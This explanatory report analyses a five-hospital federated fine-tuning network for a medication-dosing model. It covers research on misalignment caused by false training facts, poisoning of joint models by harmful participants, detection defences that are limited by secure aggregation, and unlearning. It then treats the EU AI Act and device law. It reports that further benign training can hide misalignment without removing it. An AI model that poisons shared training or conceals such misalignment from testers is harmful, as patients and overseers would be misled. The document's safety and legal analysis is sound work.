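Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that training on wrong answers can misalign a model even when the answers are not dangerous. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. With the mathematics answers, the share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. Teaching the model a single false fact could have a similar effect, and the effect was stronger when measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that it still represented the true fact as true. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples. A hospital that teaches a model a new dosing guideline contradicting the old one might create the same conflict between the training and what the model already represents as true, but the experiments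 used false facts and do not show that true corrections cause harm.

*Activation Oracles* (2025), however, reports that only one of six models became significantly misaligned after fine-tuning on an equal mix of harmful advice and ordinary conversations, and that model was misaligned in 18% of its answers. Wang and colleagues found that text written by people rarely had this effect. Hospital notes are mostly written by people and mostly correct, so they seem unlikely to change a model's character dramatically. A narrower change is harder to rule out. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in good data kept the misalignment from appearing in general tests, but not on questions that resembled the bad training data. For a medication model, those would be questions about medication.

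Two studies tested federated fine-tuning directly. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) showed that participants who train on harmful answers can cut the joint model's safety rate by as much as 70%. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found severe damage with only two bad participants in ten. A standard safety score for one eight-billion-parameter model fell from 75.77 to 20.77, while its general usefulness score rose slightly, so testing usefulness alone would not have revealed the damage.

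One eight-billion-parameter model's score on a standard safety test fell from 75.77 to 20.77 while its general usefulness score rose slightly, so testing usefulness alone would not have revealed the drop in safety.

### Privacy against audit

The two studies disagree about whether a coordinator can spot bad updates. Ye and colleagues considered them nearly indistinguishable from good ones, because both kinds teach the model to answer in detail. The six existing defences they tested improved safety by at most 4 percentage points. Tao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both kinds, and it could tell them apart. With three bad participants in ten, the safety score was 14.81 under plain averaging and 20.58 under the best of seven older defences. Three versions of their new method scored between 65.96 and 77.12, with little effect on training speed.

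The classifier and ProToken both need each participant's unmasked update. The company in the five-hospital network cannot supply these, because under secure aggregation its log would contain only masked updates.

Without the masks, updates could expose patients' records. Jacquemin (2026) notes in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* that this risk is greatest where a dataset is small or a disease is rare. Woisetschläger and colleagues describe "a natural trade-off between privacy and data audits".

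The company can test C's effect without removing any masks by running one round with five hospitals and another with only the four besides C, but this test can reveal C's update, which the masks protect. If both rounds start from the same model, and each hospital's training gives the same result twice, the company can subtract one total from the other to get that update.

Some schemes let participants verify that an update meets an agreed rule, such as a limit on its size, without seeing its contents. Woisetschläger and colleagues consider such checks promising for updates, though extending them to the underlying data still requires research. Hospital C's update would probably pass a size check, because confusing two units need not make an update unusually large.

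A network could also arrange to unmask updates later. In secure multiparty computation, each hospital splits its update into pieces and sends them to several servers. The servers can calculate the total together, but no server can read an update alone. If the servers kept the pieces and all their operators agreed, they could reassemble C's update after a serious injury. Patients' privacy would then depend on those operators not colluding for as long as the pieces exist. Cryptography of this kind also takes computing power that, according to Hatherley and colleagues, many healthcare organisations do not have.

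Giving up the masks altogether seems unwise for five hospitals that know each other. It would expose every hospital's patients in order to catch sabotage, which is probably a smaller danger than honest error. A classifier trained on harmful answers may well miss an honest error such as a confusion of units. Keeping the pieces for a limited time, together with dated copies of the records at each hospital, would preserve more of the evidence that matters.

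Some methods can reduce harmful answers without identifying which participant caused them. Ye and colleagues had the coordinator fine-tune the damaged joint model on automatically generated examples of safe and helpful answers, which raised its safety rate by up to 69 percentage points. Alber and colleagues checked models' answers against a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Because neither method traces the fault to its source, neither corrects the records at hospital C.

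### Removing a participant's influence

If hospital C leaves the network and merely stops training, its influence on the model remains. If C left after ten rounds, for example, the parameter for its drug would stay at 0.65 however long the other four hospitals kept training. In a real model, where parameters serve several purposes, subtracting C's old updates would not fully remove its influence. After the first round, the other hospitals were training a model that C had already changed, so their updates partly reflect C's records.

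The method certain to work is to return to the last version from before C joined and repeat all the later training without C. In the five-hospital case, that means starting again from the base model. *Federated Learning: a Tangible Solution for GDPR Compliance?* (Bürgler, 2025) calls retraining in response to individual requests commercially unviable. Retraining after a hospital leaves may be affordable, because hospitals leave far less often than patients ask for erasure and an adapter costs much less to train than a whole model. All the remaining hospitals would have to take part again, but they would still have their records to train on.

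Machine unlearning methods try to reach the same result with less work. They typically need either the training data or a full training history that includes each participant's contributions, and a federated network normally keeps neither in one place. A signed log could supply the history unless its updates are masked. Bürgler reports that research on federated unlearning therefore concentrates on removing whole participants. That suits a departing hospital better than a patient at C who wants only their own record removed.

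Further training on good examples requires fewer resources, but it may only suppress the behaviour. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by one dataset. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a hidden behaviour, at a rate that depended on how the bad examples had been mixed in. Dubiński and colleagues found that both mixing in good data and later harmless training could hide misalignment without removing it. A regulator worried about children's doses might accept a corrected model that passes thorough tests on the drug. Passing tests is not enough for a hospital that has lost the right to use certain records, because the records' influence may remain in the parameters.

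Withdrawal is much easier when a model has separable parts. In a model built like FlexOlmo, the network only has to delete C's block, because the blocks were trained independently. Separate blocks could also help with tracing, because an investigator could switch them on and off and count the wrong doses for all 32 combinations of five hospitals. That would make even the full Shapley calculation practical. A jointly averaged adapter cannot be divided this way. Deleting it restores the base model but also removes the contributions of all five hospitals.

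Hatherley and colleagues warn that if the network can neither trace a fault nor remove it, the developers may have to redesign the model and withdraw it from every site, which could disrupt patients' care. Hospitals A, B, D and E would then lose the tool because of one drug in Hospital C's records.

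## Who is the provider under the EU AI Act

A regulator needs somebody it can order to correct the model, even if nobody can trace the wrong dose to hospital C. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, that is usually the "provider", which is broadly the body that had the system made and released it under its own name, whether or not its records caused the error. The provider is easy to identify when a single firm builds and sells its own product, but in the five-hospital network, the company, the network as a whole and each hospital are all plausible candidates.

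### Provider and deployer

The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page in its online guide to the Act, reproduces the official definitions. A provider has to meet three conditions:

1. It develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has somebody else develop it.
2. It places the system or model on the market, or puts the system into service.
3. It does so under its own name or trademark.

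The provider can be a person, a company, a public authority or any "other body", whether or not anyone pays for the system. The first condition includes having somebody else develop the system, so a hospital can be a provider without writing any code.

The Act defines both parts of the second condition. Placing on the market means supplying something in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, either directly to the deployer or "for own use", for the purpose the provider intended. Only the first definition includes commercial activity, so a public hospital that builds a tool for its own wards and never offers it to anyone else can still be a provider.

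An institution can supply something to itself. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that "supply" in EU product law generally means making a product available, which an organisation can do for its own staff. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was writing about AI companies that use unreleased models internally, and regards it as an open question whether the Act covers them. A hospital that uses a dosing tool on patients is an easier case, because the tool has one stated purpose and doctors use it for that purpose.

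A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Hospital E is a deployer, but the doctor who accepted the wrong dose is not a separate one, because the doctor was using the tool as E's employee. Every hospital that uses the tool is a deployer and may also be its provider.

### Models and systems

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. The hospitals' model is a set of parameters, and their system also includes the software that fetches a patient's notes and shows the doctor a draft. The high-risk category applies to systems. The provider of a high-risk system has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on training data, and then monitor it in use. The provider of a general-purpose model mainly has to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and document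 the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test of which models are general-purpose. A model probably qualifies if it can generate language and its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, which is about how many it takes to train a model of one billion parameters on a large amount of data. What the model can do matters more than the number of operations, so the Commission would not count a model that can only transcribe speech, even if its training took ten times as many.

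A clinical model can therefore fall under either set of rules, or both. A language model that hospitals train from scratch to summarise notes, answer questions and write letters would probably be general-purpose. A model that can only draft medication lists would not be general-purpose, but a tool built on it could still be a high-risk system. An institution that builds its own high-risk tool on its own general-purpose model has both sets of duties.

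In the five-hospital network, the base-model supplier is normally the provider of the base model, and somebody else is the provider of the dosing tool. In the Commission's view, the fine-tuning could make somebody the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it used far more computing power than an adapter needs. If the supplier were outside the EU and its licence clearly ruled out any use of the model in the EU, but the company built the model into a tool there anyway, the Commission would regard the company as the provider of the base model too.

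The Commission also interprets "placing on the market" broadly. Its examples include a general-purpose model that an organisation uses only internally, if the use is essential to a service for other people or affects people's rights. A network that trained a broad clinical model and used it only on its own patients would seem to have placed it on the market. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which requires supply in the course of a commercial activity.

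Whether the dosing tool is a high-risk system depends mainly on the rules for medical devices. Suppose that it is.

### The Commission's example of a consortium

The official text closest to joint fine-tuning is paragraph 51 of the same guidelines, C(2025) 5045. It describes a consortium that has different people or organisations develop a general-purpose model for it and then places the model on the market. According to the European Commission, "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider", though the consortium itself might be the provider. The paragraph calls for a case-by-case assessment but gives no criteria for it.

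If the French project PARTAGES released a general-purpose model, the obvious candidate for provider would be Health Data Hub, which leads the project. The five hospitals are harder to place because they hired an outside company as coordinator, whereas the coordinator of a publicly funded project is usually the partner that leads the others. Another example in the same paragraph seems to fit the hospitals better. If one actor commissions a model from another and then places it on the market itself, the first actor is the provider. By that example, the provider would be the hospitals or their network, and the company would only be their contractor.

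The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also cover only general-purpose models, whose providers the Commission supervises itself, and do not apply to other EU laws, such as those on liability. For a high-risk dosing tool, a national authority would normally make the first decision. That authority could still use the Commission's reasoning, because the Act defines the providers of models and of systems in the same sentence.

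### The argument for the server operator

Woisetschläger and colleagues considered federated learning specifically. They concluded in 2024 that the provider is the operator of the central server, which in the five-hospital network is the company. Their argument is roughly this:

1. The Act places its duties on one central provider, who is responsible for the safe design of the whole system. EU data protection law, by contrast, assigns responsibility separately for each stage of processing.
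2. From a strictly technical point of view, both the server operator and the participants could count as providers.
3. The Act has no "joint providers", whereas data protection law has joint controllers, who together decide why and how to process personal data.
4. So the definition of a provider needs a narrower reading that suits the Act's purpose, and on that reading only the server operator is the provider.

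The wording of the Act gives the first and third premises some support, because lawmakers seem to have pictured one provider at a time. Data protection law defines a controller as somebody who decides "alone or jointly with others", but the Act's definition of a provider has no such phrase. The European Commission's *Article 25*, also in the online guide, reproduces the rules on how a high-risk system can acquire a new provider, for example after a substantial modification. The original provider then stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", although it normally has to help the new one.

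The Act has no rule on joint providers, but its definition of a provider does not rule out two bodies each meeting all three conditions for the same system. Each might then have the full set of duties, because the Act gives them no way to divide those duties.

The step from the premises to the conclusion is weaker still, because a narrower reading of the definition can only exclude parties. If the hospitals release the tool under the network's name and the company's name appears nowhere, the company fails the third condition. If the narrower reading also excludes the hospitals, the tool has no provider, which would defeat the reading's purpose. The argument works only if the company releases the tool under its own name. In that case the company meets the definition anyway, and the narrower reading only ensures that the hospitals are not providers as well.

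The operator reading suits the purpose of the Act in one respect, because the company combines the updates and can hold back a bad version. Under the Commission's guidelines, control of the parameters may similarly be an important factor when it is unclear who modified a general-purpose model.

Yet the provider of a high-risk system is also responsible for the quality of the training data, and the company cannot see any of the hospitals' records. Woisetschläger and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and propose contract terms that oblige participants to report on their data. But they warn that if the operator uses such terms to set far-reaching rules for how the hospitals handle their training data, data protection law may treat the operator as the controller and the hospitals as processors that act on its behalf.

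Article 25 partly closes the gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its duties. The list of things supplied doesn't mention data, but a training update could plausibly count as a component. The company could then require hospital C to check the units in its records and report the result. The company wouldn't have to see the records, but it would still have to trust C to do the check properly.

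The argument for treating the operator as the provider is most convincing for networks of thousands of phones, whose owners could hardly act as providers. Woisetschläger and colleagues recognise that hospitals are different, and suggest that institutions with established record-keeping and compliance procedures could accept part of the responsibility under the network's terms. Such terms can oblige a hospital to do certain work for the provider, but they do not make it a joint provider under the Act.

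### The definition applied to hospitals A to E

On a rival reading, every hospital that uses the tool under its own name is a provider. Each of the five has had the tool developed, because they jointly hired the company and supplied all the records for the fine-tuning. Each also puts the tool into service for its own use. If hospital E presents the tool to its doctors as E's own dosing tool, E appears to meet all three conditions.

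This reading stays closer to the text than the operator reading, but its results are awkward. Five hospitals would have to assess the same tool separately. Hospital E would be responsible for the quality of C's records, though it has no more access to them than the company does and plays no part in combining the updates. If an authority ordered E to correct its copy, the other four hospitals could keep using theirs until they received orders of their own.

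Whether an institution is a provider depends largely on what counts as having a system "developed". A hospital that buys a finished product and asks the seller for a few changes is just a customer. The five hospitals did far more than that, but a sixth that joined later and contributed a few hundred records would be a borderline case, because the Act sets no minimum contribution.

It is also unclear whether the network puts the tool into service once or once per hospital. If all the copies are one system, hospital A may put it into service on Monday, and hospitals B to E may just start using it on Tuesday. If each copy is a separate system, each hospital puts its own copy into service. This matters less for a hospital that puts its own name on the tool, because under Article 25 anyone who puts their name on a high-risk system already in service becomes its provider. The rule allows contracts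 to allocate the duties differently.

The likely provider therefore depends mostly on the name under which the tool is released:

| Name on the tool | Likely provider | Role of the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| The company's | The company | Deployers |
| The network's | The network, or the member that leads it | Deployers, one of which may also be the provider |
| Each hospital's own | Each hospital, for its own copy | Both providers and deployers |
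| None | Unclear, but probably each hospital | Probably both providers and deployers |

The last row matters because software that a hospital makes for itself often has no brand. It seems more sensible to treat a tool that runs inside a hospital's own records system as operating under that hospital's name than to argue that an unnamed tool has no provider. Otherwise, any institution could avoid the duties by leaving the name off.

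Hospital C has the same position in the table as the other four. Its mixed-up units do not affect whether it is a provider.

A test based on names is easy for a regulator to apply, but it lets the parties choose their provider. The hospitals could have the tool released in the name of a company with no money, medical staff or access to the training data, because the definition requires none of these. If the company is competent, however, releasing the tool in its name is probably the best arrangement for this network. A regulator would deal with one body, which would hold every version of the model and could withdraw a faulty one everywhere. Woisetschläger and colleagues' conclusion is therefore more persuasive as advice on setting up a network than as a reading of the law.

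### Networks that fit the definition poorly

**A hospital that only gives data.** Suppose hospital C contributes records but never uses the tool. C is then not a deployer and puts nothing into service. It has no provider duties, even though its records led to the injury, unless the network itself is the provider and C answers as one of its members. At most, Article 25 would require C to make a written agreement with the provider, and only if C's training updates count as components or services. If C only handed over a dataset, even that duty is doubtful.

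Many research networks exist only as a contract among their members, so no legal entity exists that could own property or defend a case in court. The words "other body" in the Act's definition of a provider may be broad enough to include such a network, and the Commission accepts that a consortium can be a provider. But an authority still needs somebody to whom it can address an order and from whom it can collect any fine. The coordinator is a practical choice, which may be why the Commission's example starts with it.

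When a network publishes the weights of a general-purpose model (the parameters needed to run it), the European Commission counts the first upload to a public repository as placing the model on the market. The provider is whoever developed and uploaded the model, not the company that hosts the repository. Providers of most models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from preparing technical documentation, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary of training content. The exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, so hospitals that allowed only research use as a precaution would lose it.

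If a clinic downloads the published weights and builds its own dosing tool, the clinic is likely to be the provider of that tool. The network could be the provider instead if it published a complete tool with instructions for drafting medication lists, because it would then have released a system with its own intended purpose. A publicly funded network might reply that it was not engaged in commercial activity. Article 3 does not define that term, and offering the tool for free does not settle whether the activity was commercial.

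Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of ...". If the five hospitals trained their model only to study federated learning, tested it on old records and published the results, nobody would be a provider. The exemption would not cover a tool that drafted lists for real patients and also supplied data for a study, because research would not be its only purpose.

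Hospitals that intend to use the tool in care are temporarily exempt. *Recital 25* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the rules should not apply to product-oriented research until the system or model reaches the market or goes into service. The network could therefore train and test its tool for years before anyone became a provider.

A trial on real patients falls between research and normal use. Under Article 3, temporary testing in real-world conditions does not count as putting a system into service if it meets the Act's conditions for such tests. If the child at hospital E had received the wrong dose in a trial that met those conditions, the tool would not yet have been in service. A hospital cannot claim this exception just by calling ordinary use a pilot.

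### When the duties start to apply

As of December 2026, the duties of high-risk providers do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. One reason was that the technical standards that help providers comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

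- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and access to education.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* includes medical devices in the second group, so the later date would probably apply to the dosing tool. Some systems released before these dates may also benefit from a grace period, whose scope the Omnibus clarified, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

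If the child had received the wrong dose in December 2026, nobody would yet have had the duties of a high-risk provider, whichever reading is correct. But the base-model supplier could already have had duties under the rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has enforced them, with fines if necessary, since 2 August 2026. Suppliers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

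The hospitals therefore have time to decide whose name goes on the tool, but little official guidance. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management. Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* (2025) that the Commission planned one set of guidelines on which systems are high-risk and another on the duties of the parties along the value chain. The Commission published the first set in May 2026, as *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, but does not appear to have published the value-chain guidelines by early December.

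## When further training makes a participant the new provider

Suppose the company releases the dosing tool under its own name and so starts out as the provider. The hospitals will want to keep training the model, because doctors adopt new drugs and old records become less useful. Two separate tests determine whether this further training makes somebody else the provider. For a general-purpose model, the European Commission looks mainly at how much computing power the further training used. For a high-risk system, the test is how the change affects the system's purpose or its compliance with the EU AI Act. A hospital that uses thousands of times less computing power than the Commission's threshold can still become the provider of a high-risk system.

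### The one-third threshold for general-purpose models

According to the Act's preamble, fine-tuning can turn one general-purpose model into another, but no article specifies how much fine-tuning that takes. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission proposed that anyone who modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if its generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. Systemic risk is the large-scale danger that the Act associates with the most advanced models. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is training that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

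The usual estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, the words or word fragments that the model trains on. For a base model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, this gives

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

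The threshold is a third of that, or $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If the five hospitals' 100,000 records average 10,000 tokens each, they contain 1 billion tokens, and one pass through them takes about $4.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, 5,000 times below the threshold. Because the parameter count is the same for the original training and the fine-tuning, the hospitals would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the supplier used. Training an adapter takes somewhat fewer operations per token, so they would need even more tokens to reach the threshold.

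The margin shrinks if the hospitals don't know how much compute the supplier used and have no means of estimating it. The Commission then substitutes a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ if the original model has systemic risk. The lower figure would apply to this base model:

| Training of the 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Share of the normal threshold | Share of the substitute threshold |
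|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the five hospitals' records | 1 billion | 0.02% | 1.3% |
| Twenty-two rounds, with one pass in each | 22 billion | 0.44% | 28% |
| One pass through 300 million such records, roughly the scale of Epic's Cosmos | 3 trillion | 60% | 3,780% |

Four courses of twenty-two rounds would exceed the substitute threshold if the Commission added them together. The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the guidelines do not settle whether successive modifications are counted together, and it advises keeping a running total. Most networks avoid the problem if their supplier publishes the model's size and training data.

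The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold. A network whose changes did reach it would have the usual duties of a general-purpose model provider, but only for those changes and the new data. If the base model had systemic risk, the network would also have to notify the Commission and assess that risk in the modified model.

### Compute as a measure of changed behaviour

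Training on trillions of extra tokens will probably change a model a great deal, but the fine-tuning experiments described earlier showed that a small amount of training can change it too. Hacker and Holweg raise this objection in *The regulation of fine-tuning* and add that some modifications involve no training. For example, a hospital can change a model's standing instructions or connect it to a database of documents.

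They would keep the one-third threshold and add a structured search for harm the modification could cause. If either test showed a major change, whoever made the modification would normally become the provider. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually not count as a major change, but fine-tuning on data with a known bias would. The search might still have missed hospital C's mixed-up units, because nobody knew about them.

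The alternative is to measure behaviour directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) studied this for the Commission's Joint Research Centre in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They warn that compute means different things for different methods, since training an adapter can take much less compute than full fine-tuning, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. Experiments are therefore needed to show how well compute, or any other proxy, predicts actual changes in behaviour.

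Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two ways of measuring how much a modified model differs from the original. The first scores both models on broad capabilities and adds up the differences. The second compares their answers question by question. They prefer the first for general-purpose models, but that score would barely change if the modified model gave the wrong unit for one children's drug. Comparing individual answers could reveal the error, provided the questions included that drug.

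Compute is a practical measure because a hospital can calculate it before training starts. The threshold also seems tolerable because a general-purpose provider's ordinary duties mostly concern documentation and copyright, and would not have prevented the wrong dose. Orrick infers that below the threshold the original supplier remains responsible for documenting the modified model. However, the Act does not oblige the modifier to tell the supplier what it changed, so the supplier may lack the information it needs.

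### Three ways to become the provider of a high-risk system

For high-risk systems, Article 25(1), in the official text that the European Commission reproduces, applies to any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that does one of the following:

- **(a) Rebranding:** it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- **(b) Substantial modification:** it substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
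- **(c) New purpose:** it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Hacker and Holweg would apply the rule on rebranding by analogy to general-purpose models. A network that named a lightly tuned model after itself would become its provider, however little compute it used. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that a modifier becomes a provider only if the model changes significantly.

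The rule on new purposes can also apply without any training. A hospital that sets up a general writing assistant to draft medication lists might turn it into a high-risk system. The rule is less clear when staff repurpose an assistant informally. Hacker and Holweg think that a company becomes a provider as soon as its personnel department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few job candidates, even if people check the results. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, finds it uncertain whether using an assistant to summarise and compare CVs is enough, and warns that many ordinary users would become providers if it were.

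Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all members, gave support or input to the paper's series, though the paper attributes its views to Schnurr alone. Technology companies would benefit from the paper's general advice to leave routine updates outside the rules. But its hospital example shows a danger that this advice could leave unaddressed.

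### Substantial modification and planned changes

Under Article 3(23), which Pacchiardi and colleagues reproduce, a change to a system is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

1. It happens after the system has reached the market or gone into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements.
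3. It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or changes the purpose for which the provider had assessed it.

The first condition excludes all training the five hospitals did before release. The third is vague, because even an improvement in accuracy could count as "affecting" compliance. Schnurr points to the Commission's Blue Guide, a general guide to EU product rules, where the test is whether the change creates a new hazard or raises the risk above the level originally assessed.

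A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment even if the original provider makes it. The Blue Guide allows the provider to reuse tests and documents for anything the change did not affect. This helps less with a language model, because one round of training can alter many behaviours at once.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not substantial if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the system must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

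Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably predict the effects of further training before seeing the new data. They know of no technique that limits in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. A plan that only announced monthly retraining would therefore leave its effects unforeseen. A provider can still decide beforehand which tests each new version must pass, and withhold any version that fails.

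Article 96, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. According to Schnurr, the Commission's AI Office was still working on them in June 2026.

### What the first provider still owes

Under Article 25(2), the first provider is no longer the provider but must still help the new one. Amendments in 2026 specified that this help includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for purposes such as testing. If hospital E became the provider of its copy, the company would have to give E its test results. It could not give E the other hospitals' records, which it never had, or warn E about the mixed-up units, which it did not know about.

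A first provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. This exemption fits the seller of a general writing assistant who rules out medical use, but it does not seem to fit the company, whose dosing tool was high-risk from the start. The amended text makes the whole "paragraph" inapplicable, which could include the sentence that ends the first provider's status as provider. But the rest of the clause mentions only cooperation and documentation, so lawmakers probably meant to remove just those duties.

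Schnurr also finds it unclear where the first provider must state such a restriction, whether the provider must also enforce it with technical safeguards, and whether separate duties under supplier agreements would survive. Schnurr adds that the Act does not seem to require a modifier to notify the first provider. The company could therefore go on thinking it was the provider of E's copy long after E had changed it.

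### Four changes to the dosing tool

Suppose the company's original assessment covers monthly training by the same five hospitals, on the same kind of records and base model, with fixed safety tests for every version. A round that stays within this plan is not a substantial modification, because Article 3(23) excludes planned changes from the definition. The Act's preamble describes continued learning as automatic adaptation, which may not include a round that people start each month, but the exclusion in Article 3(23) applies either way.

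The plan needs to compare every version with the one originally assessed. If each version may instead make one more wrong dose per 1,000 than the previous month's version, a tool that starts at 12 can reach 24 after a year without failing a test. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could consider periodic reassessments to catch small updates that add up to a substantial modification, but notes the extra burden on providers.

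If a round went beyond the plan, the company would need a new assessment but would probably remain the provider. Hospital C may have sent the update that caused the problem, but the tool on the wards changed only when the company combined the updates and released a new version. The Act has no specific rule for a modification that several institutions contribute to.

A sixth hospital, F, which specialises in kidney disease, joins with 25,000 records. Its weight is 20%, which reduces hospital A's from 40% to 32% and C's from 10% to 8%. Patients with kidney failure need lower doses of many drugs, so the joint model might start drafting doses that are too low for patients elsewhere. It might also perform badly at F, because it has been trained on few records from patients like F's.

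If the original assessment covered only five general hospitals, this is likely to be a substantial modification. The company could have planned for it by defining the purpose as drafting lists for any hospital patient, but it would then have needed evidence from the start that the tool was safe for kidney patients. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment, because that affects who must reassess the system later. Hospital F would not become the provider just by joining and sending updates.

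In every federated round, Hospital E briefly holds a version of the model that it alone has trained. This does not make E a provider under Article 25 as long as E only sends the update back and does not use that version on patients. If E tunes the finished tool on its own records and gives the result to its doctors, it may be making a substantial modification. If so, E would become the provider of its copy, and the company would remain the provider of the other four copies.

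E's new duties would cover the whole system, including any error that C's records had already introduced. This is much harsher than the rule for general-purpose models, which limits a modifier's duties to its own changes. Tuning the tool only to match E's preferred layout might not affect compliance, but E would need to test the doses to find out. The company could avoid the transfer by including local tuning in its original plan, since Article 3(23) does not require the provider to carry out a planned change itself. The company would then remain responsible for training it did not perform, so it would probably permit only narrow adjustments.

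**A new base model.** An adapter trained for one base model generally will not work on another, so if the base model is replaced, all five hospitals must repeat the fine-tuning. According to Schnurr, the legal effect of such a swap depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. A plan for routine monthly training would hardly cover it, and the preamble gives a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. The company would therefore probably need a new assessment, but it would remain the provider. The compute test helps little here because the hospitals may use no more computing power than they did the first time.

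Correcting the tool after the child's injury could also require a new assessment. Schnurr lists unlearning among the technical changes that may alter a system's risks. If the company retrained the model without hospital C's records, it would have to check that the new version had not become worse on drugs the old one had learned to handle from those records.

### Updates that affect other systems

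A planned update to one system can also make another unsafe. Schnurr imagines a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors around surgery. One estimates each patient's risk before the operation. A second uses that estimate to suggest how much anaesthetic to give, and a third uses it to set the alarm thresholds that warn ward staff when a patient deteriorates. The fourth uses the ward system's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

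The vendor of the first system then retrains it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and its estimates for elderly people become more accurate. If many elderly patients now have lower risk scores, the ward system will set looser alarm thresholds for them and may miss some who deteriorate. The ward system's vendor tested it with the old scores. Nobody has changed the ward system, and the update to the first system was planned, so neither system has a new provider.

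Schnurr leaves open who should be responsible for the combined effect. Each vendor knows its own product, but the hospital chose to connect the products and is best placed to test them together. The same situation could arise if hospital E's pharmacy software relied on the dosing tool's drafts. E could test the two together before switching to each monthly version, provided the company gave it notice and let it keep using the old version in the meantime.

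## Medical device rules for a model that hospitals build themselves

Medical device law already applies to any dosing tool that doctors use on patients, while the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Device law also largely determines whether the tool is a high-risk system under the AI Act. It makes one named manufacturer responsible for each device. If five hospitals and a company build a tool together, they have to choose which of them is the manufacturer or qualify for an exemption.

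### Clinical software as a medical device in the EU

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating a disease. A program that reads a patient's notes and proposes a dose is therefore a device, even if a doctor checks each proposal, while one that only stores notes is not.

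Devices fall into four classes, from I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to III (high risk). Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that drafts children's doses could plausibly fall into class III. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before release. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify device law, reports 51 such bodies and acknowledges that certification is often costly, slow and unpredictable.

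### One named manufacturer

The manufacturer is the natural or legal person that makes a device, or has somebody else design or make it, and markets it under its own name or trademark. The AI Act defines a provider similarly but also includes any "other body", so a network that exists only as a contract among hospitals might be a provider but cannot be a manufacturer. Its members would have to found a legal entity, or let the company or one of the hospitals put its name on the tool. A hospital that builds a tool only for its own wards does not market it, but the regulation treats the tool as put into service, so the hospital still has to comply or find an exemption.

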